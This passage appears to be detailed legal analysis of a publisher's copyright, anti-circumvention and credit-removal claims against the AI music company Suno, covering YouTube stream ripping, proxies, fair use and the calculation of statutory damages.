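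### What Judge Saylor decided in August

The labels needed permission to add their circumvention claim, and Suno argued that adding it would be futile because the claim had no basis in law. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026), issued on 18 August, Judge Saylor ruled for the labels. Neither the Supreme Court nor his own appeals court had interpreted the provision, so he drew three principles from other courts.

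A measure can control access to a work even if many people have access to it. In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), a company decrypted DVDs with unauthorised software and argued that it could have watched the same discs on a licensed player. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument because permission to decrypt a disc with a licensed player did not include permission to decrypt it by other means.

Suno relied on a different principle, that a measure doesn't control access to a work if another route to it is open. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer company used an electronic handshake to block rival toner cartridges and claimed that it protected the printer's software. But anyone who owned the printer could read the software from its memory. The appeals court reasoned that the handshake didn't control access to the software, just as a lock on the back door doesn't control access to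 a house whose front door has no lock.

Saylor also noted that using the authorised process without permission is not circumvention. In a 2004 case in New York, a company entered a competitor's website with a password issued to someone else. The court held that the company had avoided getting permission but not the password check, since it typed in a valid password.

Applying these principles, Saylor found the labels' claim plausible. He inferred that YouTube's player has to unscramble the file address before it can play anything, so even people who listen for free go through the cipher. If so, the player resembles the licensed DVD player in *VidAngel*, and YouTube offers no unprotected way to reach the files. He added that, on Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a player with every disc.

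The DVD comparison answers the point that YouTube is free well, but it answers the point that YouTube is open less fully. Studios gave DVD keys only to manufacturers that signed a licence, whereas YouTube sends its unscrambling instructions to any browser that requests a page. Suno had argued that the DVD cases were different because DVD encryption actually prevented access, but Saylor thought Suno had misread those cases.

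He left open the factual question of how YT-DL and YT-DLP reach the file. He said they might use "an issued key to decipher the rolling cipher", which would be access by authorised means, bypass the measure altogether, or fall into a grey area between the two. The public source code suggests the grey area. YT-DLP uses the instructions YouTube issues, as the company in the password case used a valid password, but it does so outside the only player YouTube authorised, which resembles what VidAngel did. Engineers can establish those facts fairly easily, but choosing between the two comparisons is a question of law for the judge.

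MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026) reported that two days later, Saylor also refused to dismiss the circumvention claim by Tony Justice and the other independent artists. Loeb & Loeb note that he adopted the reasoning from the labels' case, so the second ruling adds little support to the first.

### The New York cases and the pending appeal

Sony and other record companies made the same accusation against Udio, Suno's rival, in New York. Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, let the claim proceed on 15 April. The record companies compared the cipher to DVD encryption, and Udio replied that the two technologies work differently. Judge Hellerstein said the complaint did not explain the cipher well enough for him to tell whether that difference mattered. He found the claim plausible but said classifying the cipher "requires a greater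 factual record than the pleadings contain". He allowed Udio to raise its arguments again later.

In May he let independent musicians bring a similar claim against Udio over YouTube and Spotify, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). He saw no reason to depart from his April reasoning.

An appeals court may settle the legal question first. Yout, a stream-ripping service, sued the record industry's trade body for a declaration that it was not violating section 1201. A federal judge in Connecticut dismissed the suit in 2022, and Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, which covers New York and Connecticut. That court heard argument in February 2024, according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*, and in April 2026 Judge Hellerstein described the appeal as still pending. Suno and Udio's *Brief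 for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025) supports neither side, though both companies have an obvious interest in a narrow reading of the section. A decision would bind Judge Hellerstein but would be only persuasive authority for the judges in Massachusetts and California.

Munich's regional court has gone further than any of these judges. It found that Suno had circumvented the rolling cipher and so lacked the "lawful access" required by Europe's data-mining exception, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) lists the stream ripping among the undisputed facts, so Suno seems not to have contested in Munich how it got the files. The finding is of limited use to Reservoir, because European law protects controls on access as well as copying and the court did not have to decide which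 kind the cipher was.

### What binds the California court

None of the rulings on the cipher binds the judge in Reservoir's case, because federal district judges don't have to follow one another, even within the same court. But the California court must follow the Ninth Circuit, which decided *VidAngel* and *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about the online game World of Warcraft.

*VidAngel* favours Reservoir, for the reasons Saylor gave. *MDY* partly helps both sides. In that case, the game maker Blizzard used software to keep certain players off its servers. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not control access to the game's code, or to its individual sounds and images, because buyers already had those on their own computers. Suno could compare those files to songs that YouTube already plays for everyone. But buyers could open the game's sound files without going through the software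 that guarded the servers, while a YouTube listener may have to go through the cipher each time.

Rulings from the district court where Reservoir sued have favoured plaintiffs. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, one YouTuber sued another for ripping clips to use in reaction videos. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* dates the ruling to 23 January 2026. Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi found that Cordova had adequately alleged that measures including the rolling cipher "effectively control access to his videos", as quoted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026). She held that it did not matter that the public could watch the videos. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, criticised the ruling as part of a trend in which section 1201 is displacing ordinary copyright law for material that anyone can see.

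Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channels, and other YouTube creators have since brought several cases over AI training. On 2 October, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the case against ByteDance, TikTok's owner. She found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, in the words of Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. A week later, Judge Richard Seeborg let the creators proceed against Apple, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Judge Andre Birotte in Southern California had ruled the same way against Snap on 19 August, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).

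At a July hearing, one judge in the district questioned whether the creators' claim against Nvidia was really a copyright dispute (Miller, 2026, *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute*). Another, Beth Labson Freeman, is due on 17 December to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss a similar claim (Ted Entertainment, 2026, *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint*).

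Reservoir's stream-ripping claim will therefore probably survive a motion to dismiss. Its chances after that are much harder to judge, because the rulings so far rest on an inference about how YouTube's player works. The labels also cite *UMG Recordings v. Kurbanov*, in which a Virginia court ruled against the operator of two stream-ripping websites in 2021, but the operator had stopped defending the case, so nobody tested the labels' account of the cipher there either.

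### Proxies and blocked addresses

If Suno sent its YT-DLP requests through Bright Data, YT-DLP handled the cipher and the proxies only changed the IP address YouTube saw. Reservoir therefore needs a separate argument that changing addresses got Suno past an access control.

That argument is weak if YouTube only limited the number of requests it accepted from each address. Someone at a fresh address can play a video without supplying any information or going through a special process, so such a limit doesn't fit the statutory definition well. It restricts how fast a person can take files, but not whether they can reach them. The argument is stronger if YouTube banned a particular address, since the banned user can't get in at all from there. "Avoid" and "bypass" are broad words, and switching addresses to escape a ban is avoidance in the ordinary sense. But Suno could cite *Lexmark* in response,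 because the same video remains open to nearly every other address.

A robots.txt file is at the other extreme, because it blocks nothing and a program can ignore it. On 15 December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York ruled that ignoring it is not circumvention, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025). Gerencia lists robots.txt restrictions among the barriers it says Suno got past, but getting past them would not count as circumvention under Stein's reasoning.

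### Bot checks

Reservoir has better authority if the proxies helped Suno pass as a human visitor. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and the AI search company Perplexity in New York for getting past Google's SearchGuard. Google uses SearchGuard to keep programs out of its search results, with CAPTCHAs and tests that run in the visitor's browser. SerpApi allegedly defeated it with proxies, false browser information and other techniques for imitating people.

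The defendants argued, much as Suno does, that a measure can't control access to pages that any person can read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a front door for residents but not for other visitors. On that view, a website can control access by programs while leaving its pages open to people.

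The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *MDY*. Blizzard's software looked for bots, programs that play the game automatically, and the court held that this software controlled access to the live game world on the company's servers. Human players with an account could enter that world as long as they were not running a bot. This part of the decision binds the California court and may be Reservoir's best precedent on YouTube's bot defences.

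Suno's best reply would be the rule about borrowed passwords. If entering someone else's valid password is not circumvention, Suno could argue, then neither is using a program that correctly solves a CAPTCHA meant for people or passes a website's test by imitating a browser. The counterargument is that a password check requires only the password, whereas a bot check is meant to determine what the visitor is, so a program that passes by imitating a person defeats its purpose. A court in Los Angeles treated CAPTCHAs as an access control as early as 2007, when Ticketmaster sued a company whose software bought tickets automatically.

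Google sued SerpApi over SearchGuard in the Northern District of California, and Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed its claims in July 2026. She did not let Google amend its claims over search results with no copyrighted content, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. Other results included licensed images, but Google had not shown that the images' owners had authorised it to use SearchGuard, Search Engine Journal reported. Google amended its complaint, and SerpApi moved to dismiss again, with a hearing set for 29 September (SerpApi, 2026). The July ruling does little to weaken Reservoir's theory of bot checks, because the judge dismissed the claims for other reasons and songs are plainly copyrighted. But the point about authorisation could cause Reservoir trouble.

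The Reddit ruling also supports suing Suno without also suing Bright Data. The judge allowed the claim against Perplexity, SerpApi's customer, because Perplexity allegedly set the terms of the searches and ran them itself.

But 404 Media's report mentions only proxies, whereas Reddit alleged that proxies were one part of a scheme to look human. If Suno only spread its downloads over many IP addresses, the ruling in Reddit's case would support Reservoir much less.

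### Logins and paywalls

A login fits the statutory definition better than anything else Reservoir mentions, because nobody gets in without a password. But under the borrowed-password cases, a person who logs in with valid details has not circumvented the login. If Suno collected music through a paid Deezer subscription, it would not have violated section 1201 by logging in. Reservoir would have to show that Suno got in without valid details, for example by forging the signal a server uses to check that a user has paid.

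Even if Suno logged in to a subscription service lawfully, Reservoir could still have a claim if Suno bypassed the service's encryption. UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment quote a federal appeals court's 2024 remark that many subscription services encrypt their music and video to prevent unauthorised copying. If Suno took encrypted tracks from such a service and decrypted them outside the service's player, its conduct would resemble VidAngel's even more closely than its use of YT-DLP does. A subscriber can listen through the authorised player, just as VidAngel could have watched its discs. Nobody has yet reported what form Suno's Deezer audio took or how Suno got it.

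### Whether Reservoir is a "person injured"

Under section 1203, only a "person injured" by a violation can sue. Suno says the labels are not injured persons and that some of them also lack standing under the Constitution, which requires a concrete harm. Suno's answer gives no reasons, but the likely argument is that YouTube built and runs the cipher, so any injury from getting past it is YouTube's.

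Courts have not been receptive to standing challenges so far. In ByteDance (2026), the company argued that the YouTube creators lacked both kinds of standing, but Judge Corley found that they had plausibly alleged harm. In the Reddit case, the technological measure belonged to Google, which was not a party. The judge still held that Reddit could sue, because the statute refers to "any person injured" and is not limited to copyright owners. Reddit's financial harm was that Perplexity had less reason to buy a licence once SerpApi could supply the material.

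Reservoir can describe the same harm, and Suno's licensing deals with other music companies support that account. Reservoir also owns the works it is suing over, whereas Reddit's users wrote most of what Reddit hosts. A publisher is therefore in about as good a position as a label to show injury.

Suno could still argue that the copying, not the circumvention, caused Reservoir's loss. It could have recorded the sound as YouTube's player played it, without bypassing the cipher, and Reservoir would have lost the same licence fee. Recording the 266,041 hours in the two YouTube datasets at normal speed would take one computer about thirty years, but a thousand computers could do it in eleven days. The cipher made the collection slower and more expensive, which is weaker protection than Reservoir describes. The trial would have to decide whether that is enough to show that the circumvention caused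 the loss.

The objection is stronger against a publisher on the question of authority. A measure counts only if it operates "with the authority of the copyright owner", and a recorded song has two owners. The labels say they upload recordings to artists' official channels themselves and mark them with the symbol for a copyrighted recording. They can argue that by choosing to publish on YouTube, they authorised it to protect the files. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed by creators suing over Amazon's Nova Reel video model makes that argument, saying that uploading a video authorises and instructs YouTube to protect it.

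A publisher usually licenses the composition, and the record company or performer uploads the recording. Reservoir says YouTube carries its songs under licence. The Reddit ruling suggests that a general authorisation to control access is enough, even if the owner never approved the particular measure. The judge in that case relied on Reddit's user agreement and on specific terms in Reddit's contract with Google. Google lost in California partly because it alleged little beyond the existence of licences. Reservoir would benefit from pleading what its YouTube licence says about protecting songs from downloading, which public accounts of its complaint don't mention.

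Circumvention is hardest for Reservoir to prove for covers and live versions that strangers uploaded. Any recording of "Both Sides Now" that Suno copied can support the infringement claim, but for circumvention Reservoir must show that the particular file was protected by a measure it had authorised. An upload outside its licence might not meet that test. The labels also describe the cipher as protecting "licensed content", so some amateur recordings may not have had it.

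## What the collection evidence adds to infringement, credit removal and damages

Downloading Reservoir's songs through proxies would infringe no more than downloading them directly, because Suno would have made the same copies without permission either way. But the evidence about code and proxies could weaken Suno's fair use defence and raise the damages.

### Fair use and the source of the copies

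To decide whether copying is fair use, a court weighs its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. These factors don't include how the defendant got the work. In June 2025, two days apart, two judges of the court where Reservoir sued considered whether that matters and approached the question differently.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered each use of the books separately. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million others from pirate libraries. Alsup found that training Claude on books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He also doubted that a company could ever justify downloading pirated copies of books it could have bought,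 even if it trained on them immediately and then deleted them.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from similar pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria considered the downloading together with the training it was for. He found the training highly transformative, meaning its purpose was very different from that of the books, and ruled for Meta because the authors had no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). He said the source of the books could matter if Meta's downloads had helped the libraries stay in business, but the authors had not shown that they did.

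Judge Lin, who is probably hearing Reservoir's case, does not have to follow either ruling. If she takes Alsup's approach, Suno must justify its downloads separately from its training, and evidence of how it made them becomes central. If she takes Chhabria's, that evidence is a minor part of the argument about training.

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the AI company, Ross Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw service. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, and argued that Ross acted in bad faith by getting the headnotes through a contractor, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Reservoir's allegation is similar, but involves a proxy rather than a contractor. However, Montgomery-Reeves's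 (2026) summary of the court's reasons in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* cited Ross's "highly similar purpose" and its ambition to compete directly, and did not mention bad faith.

That reasoning may help Reservoir more than the proxies do. Suno sells songs, so it competes with songwriters more directly than a chatbot competes with novelists. But Ross's software did not generate anything new, and the court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

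Chhabria had also written that AI could flood the market with new works, including songs, and that this competition could count as harm even if no single output copied an original. In February 2026, Suno said more than 100 million people had used its platform, according to Music Business Worldwide. To use Chhabria's argument, Reservoir would need evidence about sales, streams and licence fees, which it can't get from the leaked code.

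### Whether ripping a stream is like taking a pirated book

The labels call stream ripping a kind of music piracy. In the OpenAI litigation, a similar dispute over text, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, urged the New York judge to weigh the knowing use of pirated material heavily against fair use. If courts accept that argument, Reservoir will want them to apply it to Suno's downloads.

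What troubled Alsup most about Anthropic's downloads was that the company could have bought the works. Suno, too, could have bought many of the recordings it ripped, on CD or as downloads. At a dollar a track, the two million clips from YouTube Music would have cost about $2 million. Buying them would not have given Suno permission to train on them, but it would have put Suno closer to Anthropic's position on the printed books, which Alsup accepted.

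The main difference from a pirate library is that YouTube is a licensed service. Much of its music is there with the owners' permission, and anyone can listen to it for free. A pirate library has no right to the books it offers, so every download is made from an infringing copy. Ripping from YouTube also doesn't support a pirate library, which was the connection Chhabria looked for. The comparison fits better where Suno ripped a recording that someone else had uploaded without permission.

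Reservoir's lawyers also rely on a different part of *Bartz*. Their complaints for Gerencia 360 Music and Round Hill allege that Suno engaged in "the exact same conduct" as Anthropic by keeping unlicensed copies indefinitely. The leaked code gives this claim little support, because the passages 404 Media published describe training datasets and don't show whether Suno kept the audio afterwards or used it for anything else.

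The proxies add evidence that Suno expected YouTube to object. Gerencia argues that this kind of conduct defeats fair use because the defence "presupposes good faith and fair dealing". The quotation comes from *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which a magazine published extracts from a leaked manuscript of President Ford's memoirs. But in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said it was sceptical that bad faith has any role in fair use. A judge who shares that scepticism may disregard Suno's changes of IP address but still consider that it took files it could have bought.

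A finding that Suno got past an access control would not automatically defeat fair use either, because Section 1201 states that it does not affect defences to copyright infringement. But winning on fair use might not protect Suno from the circumvention claim. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York said that the section covers circumvention, not what someone does with the material afterwards. The Ninth Circuit has left the question open. So if the training was fair use, part of Reservoir's case could depend entirely on the evidence about collection.

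### What the deals with Warner, BMG and Believe prove

Reservoir argues that Suno could have paid for its training data, citing Suno's agreements with Warner, BMG and the French music company Believe. Music Business Worldwide quotes Reservoir as saying that, by making these agreements, Suno "has all but admitted that there is a functioning market" for training licences. If such a market exists, every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee, which is a form of market harm.

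This reasoning can be circular. A copyright owner loses a fee only if the law required the user to pay one, and the fair use analysis is meant to decide whether it did. Reservoir is making this argument in a court where two judges, Alsup and Chhabria, have already refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm.

The trial judge in the Ross case took the opposite view, holding that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025). An older case also supports counting lost licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the appeals court in New York counted lost fees for photocopying journal articles because an organisation already existed to collect them. The court counted only fees from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

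Suno could reply that its deals came too late to show a market in 2023 and 2024, since Warner signed in November 2025 and BMG in August 2026. Some of the other evidence from Reservoir's lawyers is just as recent. Round Hill's complaint names several licensing businesses, including GEMA's PLAI service, which had launched less than a month earlier. Music Business Worldwide noted that GEMA says it built PLAI for tools that help creators and treats generative AI licensing as a separate subject. Still, the *Texaco* test requires only that a market was "likely to be developed", and the later deals are some evidence of that.

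Suno could also say that it was paying to end disputes. Warner had sued it, and Music Business Worldwide reported that the BMG deal settled Suno's past use of BMG's music. A company may settle even if it believes it would win, and Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim is valid. The Warner agreement also goes beyond training by letting Suno develop licensed models that use the names, voices and likenesses of artists who opt in, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno AI Scraped Over Two Million Songs in 2023-24 Hack* (2026). Part of the price must be for those extra rights.

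Reservoir would need the terms to separate the price of training from the rest, and it may not get them. In April 2026, a magistrate judge in the labels' case refused to let Universal and Sony see the Warner settlement. He called its relevance "marginal" and worried that disclosure would discourage settlements, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media*. The Believe deal may be better evidence if no lawsuit prompted it.

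### Missing credits and the two states of mind

For the credit-removal claim, Reservoir must show that Suno removed credits intentionally and at least had reason to know that doing so would help or hide infringement. The Ninth Circuit applied the second requirement strictly in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). Estate agents used CoreLogic's software to upload photographs of houses, and the software removed data from the files, including photographers' names. The photographers lost because they showed only that the missing data might make infringement easier someday. The court required evidence that CoreLogic had reason to expect that result, such as a past pattern of conduct.

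Round Hill's complaint makes the same doubtful claim as Gerencia's, that Bright Data's scraping browser leaves out the headers and footers of pages. Both complaints treat the choice to exclude them as a choice to remove credits. PayAuthors summarises Reservoir's version as an allegation that Bright Data's tools "dropped CMI", without mentioning headers or footers. The same lawyers wrote all three complaints, so Reservoir's complaint may repeat the longer version.

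Even if the browser worked that way, using it would be weak evidence of intent, because a company might choose a scraping browser to get past bot checks without thinking about the bottom of the page. Also, 404 Media reported only the use of proxies, which don't need to remove anything from a page to pass it along.

Where the credits appeared also matters. On YouTube, a song's title and performer are usually beside the video or in its description. YT-DLP by default puts the video's title in the name of the file it saves, so Suno would have kept that piece of CMI unless someone changed the setting or renamed the file. The removal theory fits lyrics websites better. Gerencia says its licences require such sites to display the title and songwriters, so a program that saved only the words would not copy the credits. Suno could answer that leaving information on a page is different from removing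 it from a work.

Round Hill makes a much stronger allegation about intent in its separate suit against Anthropic. It says Anthropic tested at least three programs for extracting text and rejected one, jusText, because it kept copyright notices, which Anthropic allegedly called "useless junk". If that is true, Anthropic compared its options and chose to drop the notices. Gerencia alleges that Suno's engineers made a similar choice, but only on information and belief, and it names no program they tested or rejected.

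Suno's handling of artist names may be more useful to Reservoir than the browser. Suno's YouTube Music workflow allegedly saved artist records, which suggests that it collected names, but Suno says it does not use them as a category of training metadata. If Suno had the names and left them out of the training descriptions, it probably did so on purpose, though it may have had an innocent reason. According to Gerencia, Suno blocks prompts that name certain artists, and a model trained without the names would be less able to imitate those artists on request. Performers' names are also not the songwriting credits that matter most to a publisher.

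Reservoir can probably get past the pleading stage without settling any of this. In March 2025, Chhabria let a similar claim against Meta proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Meta removed copyright notices to hide what it had trained on. But he ruled for Meta on that claim in June 2025, reasoning that if the training was fair use, there was no infringement for Meta to conceal. By that reasoning, Reservoir's credit-removal claim depends on defeating fair use, at least for training.

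### What makes infringement wilful

Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss, ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 1,050 songs, a finding of wilfulness raises the maximum by $126 million, about two thirds of everything Reservoir claims.

In the Ninth Circuit, infringement is wilful if the defendant knew it was infringing, was reckless about it, or deliberately avoided finding out. The court held in *Erickson Productions v. Kast* (2019) that carelessness is not enough. Gerencia alleges that Suno knew it was copying without a licence. If true, that would not by itself show that Suno knew it was infringing, because a company can knowingly copy without a licence while believing that the copying is fair use.

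Deliberate evasion would help Reservoir because someone who is blocked and comes back through another address can hardly claim to have had permission. But, as with the innocent-infringement defence, Suno could have expected YouTube to object and still believed that a court would accept fair use. Messages in which Suno's staff discussed the legal risk would be far better evidence than the proxies alone.

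The state of the law at the time also helps Suno. No American court had ruled on fair use in generative AI training when Suno apparently wrote the leaked code in 2023. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a copy shop lost its fair use defence for selling packs of course readings. The appeals court still found that the shop's view of an unsettled question was not unreasonable enough to make its infringement wilful. Suno could make the same argument.

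Suno would have a harder time defending later copying. The labels sued in June 2024, and a year later *Bartz* gave AI companies a clear warning about pirated sources. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports the labels' allegation that Suno found a roundabout way to train its newest models, version 6, on unlicensed music. If Reservoir can show that this music included its songs, it will have shown that Suno copied them after two years of litigation.

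A jury would probably set the amount within the statutory range, since the Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures* (1998) that either side can demand a jury trial on statutory damages. Jurors can consider how a defendant behaved, so evidence that Suno disguised its requests could increase an award even if they did not find the infringement wilful.

### The three-year limit and the date of the leak

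The three-year limit for copyright claims also applies to the circumvention and credit-removal claims. Reservoir is in time for anything Suno did on or after 21 October 2023. For earlier acts, it needs the discovery rule, under which the three years start when the owner learns of the copying or should have learned of it. The leaked code may describe downloads from both before and after that date.

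A file's date doesn't establish when Suno made a copy, because a program written in August 2023 could have run for months. Each new copy starts its own three-year period for suing. If Suno copied its stored audio again to train version 3, released in March 2024, some of that copying probably fell within the limit even if the original downloads did not. Download logs would show which songs Suno fetched before the cutoff.

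Reservoir doesn't need to rely on the date of 404 Media's article, as Round Hill did to explain the timing of its claims against Bright Data, because the earlier public warnings about Suno's training data, beginning with the labels' lawsuit, also came less than three years before Reservoir sued. To show that Reservoir sued too late, Suno would have to identify something before 21 October 2023 that should have alerted a publisher. Suno launched its test version that July, but Reservoir could have learned little from the existence of a music generator about which songs Suno had copied or how.

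If the discovery rule applies, Reservoir can also recover damages for the older copying. The Supreme Court held in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024) that an owner with a timely claim can collect damages however long ago the infringement happened. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the discovery rule was valid, and three justices indicated in dissent that it was not. If the Court later agreed with them, Reservoir would probably lose its claims for anything before October 2023, and the dates of individual downloads would matter much more.

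### How Reservoir gets to $186 million

Reservoir multiplies the statutory maximum on each count by 1,050:

| Count | Minimum each | Total at minimum | Maximum each | Total at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | $750 | $787,500 | $150,000 | $157,500,000 |
| Circumvention | $200 | $210,000 | $2,500 | $2,625,000 |
| Credit removal | $2,500 | $2,625,000 | $25,000 | $26,250,000 |
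| All three | $3,450 | $3,622,500 | $177,500 | $186,375,000 |

The highest possible total is more than fifty times the lowest, and both assume that Reservoir wins on every count for every song. Without a finding of wilfulness, the maximum for infringement falls to $31.5 million and the overall maximum to about $60.4 million. Reservoir's claim would shrink by up to $177,500 for each song it can't prove Suno copied.

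Anthropic agreed to settle the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026). At that rate, Reservoir would receive about $3.2 million for its songs. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic settled after Alsup had ruled against it on the pirated library, and a hit song may earn far more than most books.

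Reservoir's totals assume one award for each song on each count. For infringement, the Copyright Act limits an owner to one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it, so Reservoir would receive the same sum for "Both Sides Now" whether Suno had one recording of it or fifty. Reservoir can claim statutory damages for a song only if it registered the song before the infringement began, with a short grace period for newly published songs.

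For the other two counts, the law sets damages per violation rather than per work. If Suno ripped ten recordings of every song and each download counted as a separate act, there would be 10,500 acts of circumvention, and the maximum on that count would rise from $2.625 million to $26.25 million. Suno could argue that one automated run of YT-DLP was one act, however many files it saved, which would make the number of acts much lower.

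Violations for credit removal are also hard to count. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a federal court in Pennsylvania counted a news agency's distribution of a photograph to many subscribers as one violation. If a program stripped credits from a whole dataset, a court might count one violation or thousands. Counting one violation per song would be a convenient middle position, but Reservoir would still have to show that each song had credits attached where Suno found it and that Suno removed them.
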